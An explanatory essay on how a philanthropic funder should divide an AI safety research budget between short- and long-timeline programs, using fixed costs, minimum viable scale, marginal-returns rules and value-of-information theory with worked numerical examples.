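# Fixed costs, minimum viable scale and increasing returns in AI safety research programs

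## The decision: dividing AI safety work between short and long timelines

AI safety research is work on keeping advanced AI systems under human control and limiting the harm they do. Philanthropic funders pay for much of this work outside AI companies. They have to plan without knowing when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and politics about as deeply as industrialization did. Some safety projects produce useful results within months and others need years, so a funder who changes her mind about the arrival date may also want to change what she pays for. How much she should change depends partly on what it costs to start a research group, run one, and restart one after closing it.

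Suppose a funder gives away $5 million a year. Half goes to a rapid-evaluation team that tests new AI models for dangerous abilities and publishes within weeks. The other half goes to a theory group that is looking for a mathematical account of why neural networks behave as they do and expects to need years. Nobody else funds either group. The funder chose the even split when she put the chance of short timelines at 50%, and new evidence has raised her estimate to 65%. Should she trim the theory group or close it?

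### Timeline scenarios and the work that suits them

A timeline scenario is an assumption about when transformative AI arrives. In the example, "short" means within three years and "long" means after ten; the example ignores the years in between to keep the arithmetic simple. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, of 2035 and of 2045. If the date is 2027, the world will look much as it does now, one of today's leading American companies will be ahead, and there will be little time to train new people. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and the safety community will have had two more decades to learn and grow. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are therefore worth most if transformative AI arrives soon. Recruiting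 high-school students is worth more if it arrives late, as is backing candidates for state office, who need years to reach an influential position.

A recent assessment by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, is a good example of work that pays off fast. In August 2026 a small METR team began to examine whether AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the job took eleven weeks and about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5, and within about a week prominent forecasters had revised their forecasts because of it. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, then urged outside groups to do more assessments of this kind, and complained that most nontechnical people in AI safety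 were not doing anything likely to pay off within six to twelve months. The eleven weeks do not include the time it took to set up METR itself.

The theory group resembles the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley, which Paul Christiano founded in 2021. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, says ARC is known for being unusually abstract. Its researchers want to explain, step by step, how a network's internal computations produce its behavior, and then use that explanation to predict how it will act in new situations. A researcher who first interned at ARC in 2022 described 2025 on its website as the year of its fastest theoretical progress since then. A funder who wanted results within two years of ARC's founding would have left before that progress.

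The theory group in the example needs years, but theory work doesn't necessarily require long timelines. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, yet he runs a theory group, ARC. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He also sees a significant probability that, if the approach is going to fail, they will find out within six to twelve months. He is hiring someone to automate as much of ARC's work as possible, which could shorten the wait for results. The funder needs to know when a program would produce useful results and how soon she could tell that it won't, and its subject matter is a poor guide to either.

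Her fifteen-point shift is small compared with how much some forecasters changed their views in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in August, changed little, and one of its authors still gave a 20% chance that this milestone would come after January 2035. After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect AI that can replace a company's human *researchers* to arrive in 2027. Previously, even the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, called it the most important news about AI risk in the last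 couple of years.

The funder can't use these numbers directly in her budget because they are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development, and her own probability has to allow for a slowdown. Forecasters could also move them back. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, but Lorica notes that the figure runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz puts the chance of the automated researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He rejects any plan that needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow or that would fail if the researcher didn't arrive that year.

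Budget shares need not match the probabilities of the scenarios. In its note, Forethought separates how likely a scenario is from its "leverage", the good one can do if it happens. For reducing the risk of an AI takeover, Forethought tentatively favors the shorter end of a two-to-ten-year range for people who can do the work themselves, and the longer end for donors. Money is hard to spend well when there is no time to build organizations to spend it. The example sets leverage equal in the two scenarios, so only the probabilities and costs matter.

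### What a program costs and what it returns

Suppose the theory group cost $1 million to found. The money went on finding a director, registering a legal entity and supporting the first researchers while they worked out what to study. Economists call this a set-up cost, a one-time expense that a program must pay before it produces anything and cannot recover. Since then the group has spent $500,000 a year on its director, office and accounts. This is overhead, a recurring expense that does not vary with the amount of research produced. Overhead pays for work such as the hiring, communication, funding and project management that Christiano wants someone to take over in ARC's advertisement for a chief of staff. "Fixed cost" covers both set-up cost and overhead.

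The group's output for its annual budget might look like this. The numbers are invented, and a "unit" of useful work is whatever the funder cares about.

```
useful work
per year
  9 |                                   *
  8 |                             *
  7 |
  6 |                       *
  5 |
  4 |
  3 |                 *
  2 |
  1 |           *
  0 *-----*----------------------------------
    0    0.5   1.0   1.5   2.0   2.5   3.0
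           annual budget, $ million
```

The first $500,000 goes entirely to overhead and produces no research. The minimum viable scale, the smallest size at which a program produces useful work, lies just above that point. Between $500,000 and $2 million the group has increasing returns, with successive half-millions adding one, two and then three units of research, perhaps because the researchers now have colleagues who can check their proofs. Beyond $2 million returns diminish, and each further half-million adds less than the last. The minimum efficient scale, where output per dollar is highest, is $2.5 million. At that size the group produces 3.2 units per million dollars, compared with 3 at either $2 million or $3 million.

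The theory group gets $2.5 million today, which puts it at its minimum efficient scale. If the funder set budget shares equal to her probabilities, the group would get 35% of $5 million, or $1.75 million. On the curve, its output would fall from 8 units to about 4.5, so a 30% budget cut would reduce output by about 44%. If returns diminished from the first dollar, a 30% cut would reduce output by at most 30%.

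Whether the cut is still worth making depends on what the evaluators do with the extra $750,000. They may not be able to do much with it this year. When good evaluators are scarce and take months to train, the field has limited absorptive capacity, which is the amount of new money it can turn into useful work within a given time.

The same curve can also make it best to give one program nothing, which economists call a corner solution. Suppose a poorer funder has $2.5 million and considers the two scenarios equally likely. She can fund two programs that both follow the curve above, each useful only in its own scenario. If she splits the money, each program gets $1.25 million and produces 2 units, so she gets 2 useful units in either scenario. If she gives everything to one program, it produces 8 units with a 50% chance of being the right one, for an expected 4, so she should pick one. The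 richer funder, with $5 million and the same odds, gets 8 useful units for certain from an even split. Concentrating would be better only if one program produced more than 16 units on $5 million, and the curve, already flattening at 9, gives no reason to expect that. So even when returns increase over part of the range, the best division depends heavily on how large the budget is compared with the size at which a program works well.

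### Founding a program and continuing one

The $1 million the funder paid to set up the theory group is a sunk cost. She cannot recover it by closing the group, so it should not affect her decision whether to continue. Overhead should, because closing the group would end it, except for any lease or notice period that runs for a few more months.

So it can be right to continue an existing organization but wrong to found an otherwise identical one. Suppose she expects the theory group's work to matter for two more years, and the group costs $2.5 million and produces 8 units of useful work each year. A new group would cost her $6 million for 16 units, or $375,000 a unit. The existing group would cost $5 million for the same output, or about $313,000 a unit. If her best alternative costs $350,000 a unit, she should keep the existing group but would be wrong to found a new one.

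Some people wrongly keep a program going because they have put so much into it. Others wrongly close one because they would not start it now, forgetting that they may want it back. The set-up costs they have already paid are sunk, but the decision to close should take into account any they would have to pay again to restart the program in 2030.

### Commitments that come in lumps

A funder can add or remove a single researcher's salary fairly smoothly, but much of what she pays for in AI safety comes in larger pieces.

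An organization has the most obvious fixed costs, since its director and operations staff cost about the same whether they support five researchers or eight. An empirical lab, where engineers run experiments on AI models, also needs computing power and people to manage it. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). That is about seven times the example funder's annual budget.

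Training programs admit people in cohorts once or twice a year, with short application windows, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). By October 2026, many of the coming winter's cohorts had already closed to applicants. A funder who skips a cycle waits six or twelve months for the next one, which is a long time if she thinks transformative AI is three years away.

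A research agenda can be hard to divide even when it costs little, because it depends on what a few people know. At the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), one researcher leads the work on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which are changes to how AI systems would bargain with one another that leave no party worse off. *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans* (DiGiovanni, 2026) presents the 2027 program as that researcher's own plans. If a 30% cut to such an agenda caused its leader to leave, it is hard to see how the agenda would shrink by only 30%.

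### Four answers, and the facts that divide them

People who have thought about the funder's problem could give her four different answers.

- Adjust gradually: move budget shares a little whenever the probabilities move a little, so that the theory group shrinks now and grows again if she changes her mind.
- Concentrate: pay for a program at a size where it works well, or don't pay for it.
- Keep a small core: cut the theory group down to a retained core, the few people and resources that would let it grow again.
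- Close and rebuild later: shut the group, spend all the money on what matters now, and accept a restart cost, the extra money and time that rebuilding from nothing would take, if long timelines come back into favor.

The disagreement is largely about facts. If set-up costs and overheads are small compared with a typical grant, most programs have diminishing returns, and it is hard to do better than adjusting gradually. Concentrating funding makes sense only if those costs are large or if research groups have a critical mass, a size below which the quality of their work or their chance of survival falls sharply. The number of other funders also matters. When several support the same program, one of them can cut her share by a third without bringing the program close to its minimum viable scale.

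Whether to keep a core or close a group depends on how fast the group's abilities decay once its people leave, what it costs to restore those abilities, and how few people can preserve them in the meantime. In the example, a core costing $750,000 a year would take 30% of the theory group's present budget and produce about a sixteenth of the group's present output. Its value would have to come almost entirely from the money and time it saved in a later restart.

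## The case for adjusting budgets gradually

The argument for adjusting gradually rests on the assumption that research has diminishing returns from the first dollar.

### The equal-marginal-returns rule

Call the funder's budget B, and suppose she gives x to the evaluators and B − x to the theorists. The evaluators produce f(x) units of useful work, which matter only if timelines are short. The theorists produce g(B − x), which matter only if timelines are long. If p is her probability of short timelines, the useful work she can expect is

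```
p·f(x) + (1 − p)·g(B − x)
```

Now she moves one more dollar to the evaluators. She gains p·f′(x), where f′(x) is their marginal return, the extra work they do with that dollar. She loses (1 − p)·g′(B − x). While the gain is larger than the loss, she should keep moving money. If returns diminish, each dollar she moves makes the next one worth less to the evaluators and more to the theorists, so the gap closes. She should stop where

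```
p·f′(x) = (1 − p)·g′(B − x)
```

Some large funders try to work this way. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes how Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, compares causes in global health. In her example, a grantmaker chooses between malaria in sub-Saharan Africa and childhood cancer in the United States. Preventive malaria drugs cost roughly $5 to $6.50 per child per year, so the grantmaker starts with malaria and funds the cheapest opportunities first. The grantmaker turns to cancer only when the next dollar for malaria would save no more lives than a dollar for cancer, and may end up funding both but giving far more to malaria. Open Philanthropy did not use this framework for catastrophic risks such as AI, and Oehlsen concedes that it may lead staff to overrate marginal changes and underrate the chance of transformation.

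To set a budget with the rule, the funder needs to know how fast returns diminish. Suppose useful work grows with the logarithm of spending, so that f(x) = k·ln(x). The marginal return is then k/x, which halves when a program's spending doubles. If both programs have the same k, the rule becomes p/x = (1 − p)/(B − x), which gives x = pB, so each program's share of the budget equals the probability of the scenario it serves. When the funder's probability of short timelines rises from 50% to 65%, she moves 15% of her budget, or $750,000. Each further percentage point moves another $50,000, and there is no threshold at which she has to make a drastic choice.

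The example assumes equal stakes by using the same k for both scenarios. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that early risks deserve extra weight because more people will be around to work on the later ones. The paper also raised the possibility that the AI field was underinvesting in preparation for early arrival, even though early arrival was relatively unlikely. If a unit of useful work counted twice as much in the short scenario, the evaluators would get 67% of the budget at even odds and 79% if the short scenario had a 65% probability. These shares differ from those in the example, but they would still change smoothly with the odds.

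Budgets would move less if the programs overlapped. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises decision-makers to favor investments that keep their value across scenarios, such as evaluation standards and monitoring. If the evaluators' work kept half its value under long timelines, instead of none, and returns were logarithmic, the same change of mind would raise their share of the budget from 60% to 70%.

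### Where diminishing returns come from

The logarithmic curve has some theoretical support. In a pair of essays on research funding, Cotton-Barratt proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many different problems. He assumes that some problems are thousands of times harder than others, that there are about as many problems at each order of magnitude of difficulty, and that hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones. Researchers who start with the easiest problems then have to spend about ten times as much on each order of magnitude as on the one before, for about the same benefit, so each doubling of total spending produces roughly the same amount of progress.

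Cotton-Barratt also checked what happens if researchers can't tell which problems are easy and work on all of them at once. In one simulation with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, the marginal return fell to about a quarter of its initial value as total spending rose from 200 to 1,000 units. Exactly logarithmic returns would have cut it to a fifth, so the logarithmic approximation held up fairly well.

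Some historical evidence supports the law of logarithmic returns. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources devoted to science grow exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. New drug approvals in the United States look similar, though Cotton-Barratt notes that easy discoveries running out may not fully explain this. He expects the law to fail at the start of a field, where returns may be higher, and near its end, where they may be lower.

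The law also excludes fields in which one discovery is worth far more than all the others, so it doesn't cover the theory group, which is looking for one big result. But according to a post from the Global Priorities Project, returns to work on a single problem can be logarithmic *in expectation* when nobody knows how hard the problem is. Suppose the theorists' problem might take anywhere from $2.5 million to $250 million to solve, with equal probability on each doubling in between. Then going from $5 million to $10 million raises the chance of success by about 15 percentage points, and so does going from $50 million to $100 million.

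This argument works only if the funder doesn't know any part of the cost. The Global Priorities Project gives the example of a task with one part of unknown difficulty and another that predictably costs 1,000 units. Nobody can finish the task for less than 1,000, so the first few doublings of the budget don't raise the chance of success at all. Similarly, increasing the budget for vaccinating the world against COVID-19 from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing on its own, because distributing the doses was always going to cost billions.

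Logarithmic returns also explain why many philanthropists look for neglected causes. If the marginal return is k/x, an extra dollar does a hundred times as much good in a cause with a hundredth of the money, provided the two causes are equally important and equally easy to make progress on. Oehlsen estimates that philanthropists spend about 45 cents on lead exposure for each year of healthy life it destroys, around a hundredth of the figure for malaria and tuberculosis, and treats the gap as a sign that cheap opportunities remain. Critics of the neglectedness criterion object that a field can be too small to function.

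### How far a change of mind should move the money

Logarithmic returns are a special case of what economists call isoelastic returns, where a given percentage increase in spending lowers the marginal return by the same percentage whatever the starting point. The marginal return is proportional to x^(−η), where x is spending and η measures how steeply returns diminish. When η is 1, doubling spending halves the marginal return, and total returns are logarithmic. When η is 0.5, doubling spending lowers the marginal return by only 29%, and total returns grow with the square root of spending.

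Returns are isoelastic if grant opportunities follow a Pareto distribution, which is a precise version of the common belief that a few opportunities are superb and a great many are mediocre. Under this distribution, each time a funder halves the good she demands per dollar, the amount she could spend grows by the same factor. If that factor is four and she funds the best opportunities first, she has to spend four times as much before her marginal return halves, which is what an η of 0.5 means. More generally, if the amount she could spend on opportunities that do at least q good per dollar is proportional to q^(−α), then η = 1/α.

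Putting isoelastic returns into the rule gives

```
x / (B − x) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/η)
```

so the same change in probability can move very different amounts of money. In each row below, the funder starts from an even split of her $5 million and raises her probability of short timelines to 65%.

| Returns to spending | η | Evaluators' new share | Money moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1 | 65% | $750,000 |
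| Spending to the power 0.3 | 0.7 | 71% | $1.0 million |
| Square root | 0.5 | 78% | $1.4 million |
| Spending to the power 0.625 | 0.375 | 84% | $1.7 million |

The lower rows are plausible. Open Philanthropy has used an η of 0.375 to model the grants of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in young ones. Such counts may be a poor measure of progress. Still, AI safety is a young field, and with square-root returns the funder would cut the theory group's budget by more than half, to about $1.1 million. Adjusting in proportion to probability is only one special case, and a funder who believes in smooth returns may still have to make deep cuts.

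### Small errors are cheap

Near the best division of the budget, the next dollar does almost as much good in either program, so getting the split slightly wrong matters little. Suppose returns are logarithmic and the funder keeps an even split after her probability rises to 65%. She does as badly as if she had adjusted perfectly but lost 4.5% of her budget, about $220,000 a year. If her probability had risen only to 55%, the equivalent loss would have been 0.5%, or $25,000. The loss grows roughly with the square of the error.

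A more elaborate model gives a similar result for the timing of spending. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) imagine a single funder who decides each year how much to spend on research, how much to spend on influence over AI development, and how much to save. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Spending on research and spending on influence both have diminishing returns from the first dollar. Doubling a year's research spending raises that year's growth in research by 23%, and doubling influence spending raises growth in influence by 15%. These figures are Cook's guesses, and he says he sometimes spent no more than five minutes on a parameter.

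In a follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) examined how much the funder would gain by revising her plans when her beliefs changed. He mixed two forecasts, one with a median of 2027 and the other with a median of 2039. Moving between 40% and 60% confidence in the earlier forecast barely changed the best schedule, and revising the schedule after a shift of less than ten percentage points brought little or no benefit. But replanning after a switch from near certainty in the later forecast to near certainty in the earlier one raised the chance of a good outcome by about 40% in relative terms. Replanning after the opposite switch raised it by about 20%.

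This is good news for a funder who worries that her probability is wrong, but it weakens the case for acting on every update. If moving $750,000 gains her the equivalent of only $220,000, then severance pay, lost time and a demoralized theory group could easily outweigh that gain. Even with smooth returns, she might do better to wait until her beliefs have changed a lot.

### What a model without fixed costs cannot show

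Cook and Corlouer allow for a kind of increasing returns. In their model, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as research and influence accumulate. But that curve describes the whole community's preparation. The equations don't include the cost of founding a particular group or paying its director, so a funder can't use Cook's finding about small updates to predict what happens when a small cut pushes a group below its minimum viable scale.

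The logarithmic model has the same gap, and its assumptions rule out closing a program. As spending approaches zero, the marginal return k/x grows without limit, so the first dollar is always worth giving. Under this model, a funder who was 99% sure of short timelines would still give the theorists $50,000 a year, which would cover only a tenth of their overhead.

Equal marginal returns can still be a useful test when there are fixed costs, as long as the funder uses the actual output curve. Suppose the evaluators and the theorists have the same curve, and each group now gets $2.5 million and produces 8 units. Moving $500,000 from the theorists to the evaluators would add one unit of the evaluators' work and remove two of the theorists'. That is worth doing only if short timelines are more than twice as likely as long ones, or above 67%, so a funder who puts the probability at 65% should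 leave the budget alone.

The test can also badly mislead a funder. The poorer funder satisfies the rule by splitting her $2.5 million evenly, even though no other way of spending the full amount does worse. Where returns are increasing, marginal returns can be equal at the worst allocation, and a funder who considers only small changes may never find that out.

### Planning for the whole range of dates

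Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, makes an argument for a mixed portfolio that does not depend on the shape of a returns curve in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026). He thinks experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around one date. Even Kokotajlo, whom people associate with short timelines, had a very wide forecast when Ord wrote. His most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then and a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred.

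Ord wants governments to do much more to prepare for the early arrival of advanced AI. He suspects that people already working on AI safety focus on early arrival too much and have gone from hedging against it to betting on it, though he admits it is hard to see the community's full portfolio of work. He would keep projects in that portfolio that need five to ten years, such as new research fields, organizations and foundational research.

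Ord's example is a book. Planning it, finding a publisher, writing it and waiting for it to influence people takes about five years, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 1 in 5. If the book is worth V when it arrives in time and nothing when it arrives too late, its expected value is 0.8V. It is therefore a better choice than a quick project that is sure to finish in time if V is more than 1.25 times the quick project's value. Ord thinks people's best option is often several times better than their second best.

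The conclusion depends heavily on the 1 in 5 figure. If transformative AI had a 50% chance of arriving first, the book would need to be twice as valuable, and at 80% it would need to be five times as valuable. In the funder's case, the theory group's work matters only with probability 35%, so a unit of it has to be worth nearly three times as much as a unit that is useful either way. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord accepts that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value, but says this hardly matters if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good, though he does not think such projects are always the better choice. In the Forethought essay, he also counts the extra value of working on AI safety now, while few people do, and guesses that when the best option needs five to ten years, it would remain the best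 about half the time. One reader replied that most people should focus on short timelines anyway.

Ord worries about everyone making the same bet, but he does not ask each person to split their time according to the probabilities. He told Wiblin that people who can achieve something now should keep at it, and that those with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade should not drop it because AI might arrive first. If a hundred equally productive researchers had divided evenly between the two scenarios, a shift to 65% would mean that fifteen changed jobs and eighty-five carried on. This would move 15% of the community's effort while each researcher remained fully committed to one kind of work.

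Donors can specialize too. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* discusses how to divide money between moral outlooks, such as those that count animals and those that don't, and gives diminishing returns as one reason to spread it. A large donor who puts everything into one area eventually runs out of good opportunities there, while a smaller donor may do well to stay in one area. But someone still has to fund the areas each donor leaves out. The theory group has no other supporter, so specialization would make the funder's choice easier only if other donors took on part of the cost, or if there were enough similar groups that their separate openings and closures added up to gradual change overall.

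## The case for funding a program properly or not at all

With logarithmic or square-root returns, the first dollar given to a program is always worthwhile, so no program's budget should be zero. If either curve also includes a fixed cost, zero can be the best budget.

### Two programs with a fixed cost each

In this model a program costs F before it produces anything. A program that receives x produces √(x − F) units of useful work if x is more than F, and nothing otherwise. One program's work has value only in the more likely scenario, which has probability p, and the other's only in the less likely one, which has probability q = 1 − p. The funder has B to spend.

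If she funds only the likelier program, she pays F once, and the useful work she can expect is

```
p·√(B − F)
```

If she funds both, she pays F twice and has B − 2F left for research. Equal marginal returns are still the right way to divide that remainder, and with square-root returns they give the two programs research money in the ratio p² to q². She can then expect

```
√(p² + q²) · √(B − 2F)
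```

Squaring the two expressions and rearranging shows that funding both is better when

```
(q/p)² > F / (B − 2F)
```

The left side is 1 when the scenarios are equally likely and falls toward zero as one of them becomes certain. The right side is the cost of opening the second program divided by the research money left after both are open. With a budget of 3F, the right side is also 1, so a funder with 3F or less never does better by splitting her money, even when the scenarios are equally likely. The minimum efficient scale, where √(x − F)/x is highest, is 2F, so a second program is worth opening only if she has more than one and a half times that amount.

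Suppose a funder has $10 million and two programs that each have a fixed cost of $2 million. The right side is then 2/6, or one third, so she should fund both as long as p is between about 37% and 63%. At the upper limit, the weaker program gets $3.5 million, of which $1.5 million pays for research. If p rises a fraction of a point further, she should give all $10 million to the stronger program. Without fixed costs, the weaker program would get $2.5 million at the upper limit, and its grant would shrink gradually as p rose, to about $1.6 million at 70% and $120,000 at 90%. The fixed cost therefore makes the weaker program's grant larger up to the limit, because the grant has to cover overhead, and eliminates it beyond that.

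The size of the fixed cost matters a great deal. Each row below assumes a budget of $10 million.

| Fixed cost of each program | Highest p at which to fund both | Weaker program's last grant before closure |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | Shrinks smoothly to zero |
| $0.5 million | 81% | $1.0 million |
| $1 million | 74% | $1.9 million |
| $2 million | 63% | $3.5 million |
| $3 million | 54% | $4.7 million |
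| $3.4 million or more | Never fund both | None |

In this model, the last grant is always between 1.5F and 2F, however large the budget, so a program should get either nothing or at least 1.5 times its fixed cost, F.

The funder with $5 million and two groups that each have $500,000 of overhead matches the third row with every amount halved. If her groups followed this curve, she should keep both until her probability of short timelines passed 74%. At 65%, she should give the theorists $1.4 million, compared with $1.1 million if they had no overhead. After her fifteen-point change of mind, she should therefore cut the theorists' funding deeply but keep their group open.

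### Why small steps miss the best budget

When programs have diminishing returns, meaning that no unit of money does more good than the one before it in the same program, a funder can always find the best allocation by handing out her budget one unit at a time, each time to the program where the next unit does the most good. *Resource Allocation Based on Past Incident Patterns* (2026) sets out this procedure.

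When programs have fixed costs, a funder who checks only whether the next dollar would do more good elsewhere can't get started, because neither the first dollar nor the millionth produces anything in either program. Starting with all $10 million in one program doesn't help. At even odds, funding both would give her 22% more useful work, but the first $2 million she moves only covers the second program's fixed cost, and taking that money from the first program's research cuts her expected output by 13%. She has to move nearly $2.2 million before she is better off than when she began, so checking one dollar at a time would never lead her to move any.

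The funder has to compare whole budgets, first choosing which programs to fund and then using marginal returns to divide the money among them. Agnetis, Grande and Pacifici (2008), in *Demand allocation with latency cost functions*, studied a problem with the same structure, in which a planner divides a fixed demand among facilities that have a fixed opening cost and become less efficient as they fill up. Dividing the demand is easy once the planner has chosen the facilities, and the whole problem is easy if opening them is free. If all the facilities are identical, the planner can keep opening them as long as each one's fixed cost is no more than it saves by reducing the load on the others. In general, though, choosing which facilities to open is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. *DELMU* (2018), a paper on routing data through mobile networks,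 gives a similar result for maximizing a sum of S-shaped curves.

This shouldn't worry most AI safety funders. Twenty programs can be combined in about a million ways, and a computer could compare them all in moments. It's much harder to find out what the curves look like.

### S-shaped returns

Few funders know a program's fixed cost exactly. If this funder thinks every value from zero to $4 million is equally likely, even a $1 million grant has some chance of producing research. But her expected output rises with the 1.5th power of the grant up to $4 million, so doubling a small grant multiplies its expected output by about 2.8. Above $4 million, each additional dollar adds less than the one before. A grant of about $4.6 million produces the most expected output per dollar, slightly more than the $4 million she would calculate from the average fixed cost. Her uncertainty replaces the sharp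 threshold with an S-shaped curve, but small grants are still a bad idea.

Spreading money out is a mistake on the steepening part of such a curve. Suppose two equally valuable programs are both on that part, and one is slightly larger. Moving a dollar from the smaller program to the larger one adds more value than it removes, and the net gain grows with each further dollar. The funder should keep moving money until the larger program reaches the flatter part of its curve or the smaller one has nothing left.

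Small uncertainties can therefore have large consequences for a program's staff. In the $10 million example, the weaker program goes from a functioning budget to none when the odds move from 63% to 64%. The funder has little at stake at that point, because funding both programs is almost as good as funding only the stronger one. If she wrongly keeps both at 65%, she gets 1.6% less useful work, and at 70% she gets about 6% less. If she wrongly closes the weaker program when the odds are even, she gets 18% less. The loss grows roughly in proportion to how far she is past the threshold, whereas with smooth returns it grows with the square of the error. It is still small enough near the threshold that she shouldn't agonize over a percentage point or two.

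Fixed costs also give funders more reason to coordinate. If a program has a fixed cost of $2 million and two funders have $1.5 million each, neither grant would achieve anything alone, but together they would produce one unit of work. Whether the first funder should give therefore depends on whether the second will. The first could resolve this by pledging to give only if the second does too. Under diminishing returns, each funder could look for the best use of her next dollar without needing to coordinate with the other.

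### Specialists and shared tools

Research programs may have increasing returns for the same reasons as small charities. In *Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Ben Todd argues that, contrary to common belief, a charity's fifth employee need not achieve less than its fourth. In a one-person organization, the same person does the marketing, the operations and the main work, whereas a larger one can hire a specialist for each and spread fixed costs, such as legal registration, over more work. He expects these advantages to outweigh diminishing returns while an organization is small, so that its total output follows an S-curve as it grows.

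Research tools work similarly. Suppose engineers could build and maintain software for $300,000 a year that makes every researcher 20% more productive. For five researchers who cost $200,000 each, the gain is worth $200,000, which is less than the software costs. For ten, it is worth $400,000. A lab that grows from five researchers to ten and adds the software therefore gets 2.4 times the output for 2.3 times the cost.

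Todd's main example is Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. It had about a thousand members and a team of five, its membership had roughly doubled in 2014, and its cost per new member was falling. He guessed that each additional employee was achieving more than the last. But a falling average cost is weak evidence for that. In the model with F = $2 million, marginal returns start to diminish as soon as a program has covered its fixed cost, yet its average cost per unit keeps falling until its budget reaches $4 million. Giving What We Can could also have had diminishing marginal returns while its average cost fell. Its growth could also have come from earlier members telling their friends.

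*Grow vs stay small for startup nonprofits* (2026) takes the opposite view of small organizations. It argues that staying small makes them more cost-effective by default, much as a private individual can find better returns than Berkshire Hathaway, which holds $382 billion in cash because it can't find good enough investments at its size. The post still recommends growth, because a large organization can do more good in total even if each dollar does less. Both essays advise founders to grow, but for opposite reasons. A funder with a fixed budget should help a few small groups grow if Todd is right, but fund more small groups if they are more efficient.

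### When a little information is worth nothing

Another, more theoretical reason to expect increasing returns in research comes from the value of information. Say an AI company must choose between two ways of monitoring a new model, and its staff think there is a 70% chance that the first is better. If they commission a study that is right 60% of the time and it favors the second method, their confidence in the first falls only to about 61%. They still choose the first, so the study makes no difference. Only a study that is right more than 70% of the time can change their choice. One that is right 80% of the time would raise their chance of choosing the better method from 70% to 80%. The money spent raising a study's accuracy from 50%, the same as a coin toss, to 70% therefore buys nothing unless they spend more to raise it further.

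The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general result of this kind in 1984. It also covers decisions that can be adjusted by degrees, such as how many staff to assign to monitoring. A tiny study would change that number only slightly, and because the company had already chosen the best number given what it knew, the change would bring almost no benefit. Under the theorem's conditions, the marginal value of information is zero when the decision-maker has none. If more information is ever worth something, it must therefore have increasing returns over some range. Radner and Stiglitz concluded that people won't buy small quantities of information and will tend to specialize in producing it.

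*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) sets out what the theorem requires. The original version assumes finitely many states of the world and finitely many possible study results. The probabilities of those results and the best decision must both change smoothly as the study grows from nothing. Chade and Schlee extended the theorem to infinitely many states and results, and then looked for cases where it fails.

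One such case is a study with a small chance of settling the question outright. A cheap test might have a 10% chance of finding a fatal flaw in the first monitoring method if that method is the worse one, with no risk of a false alarm. That test raises the company's chance of choosing correctly from 70% to 73%, and a test with a 20% chance raises it to 76%, so the first dollars are worth as much as the next. The theorem also fails if the company starts with no preference between the methods, because then even a study that is right 51% of the time is worth something.

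How researchers acquire information also matters. Several economists have modeled it as a growing number of independent observations and found that the first few are valuable. Chade and Schlee agree that this can happen, but they constructed an example in which each additional observation is worth more than the last, no matter how many there are. They call their conditions strong, yet conclude that increasing returns are hard to rule out in any fairly general model. In *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, De Lara and Gilotte (2007) found a condition, dependent only on the kind of information available, under which the first bit of information is worthless to everyone. If the condition fails, that first bit is valuable for at least one decision.

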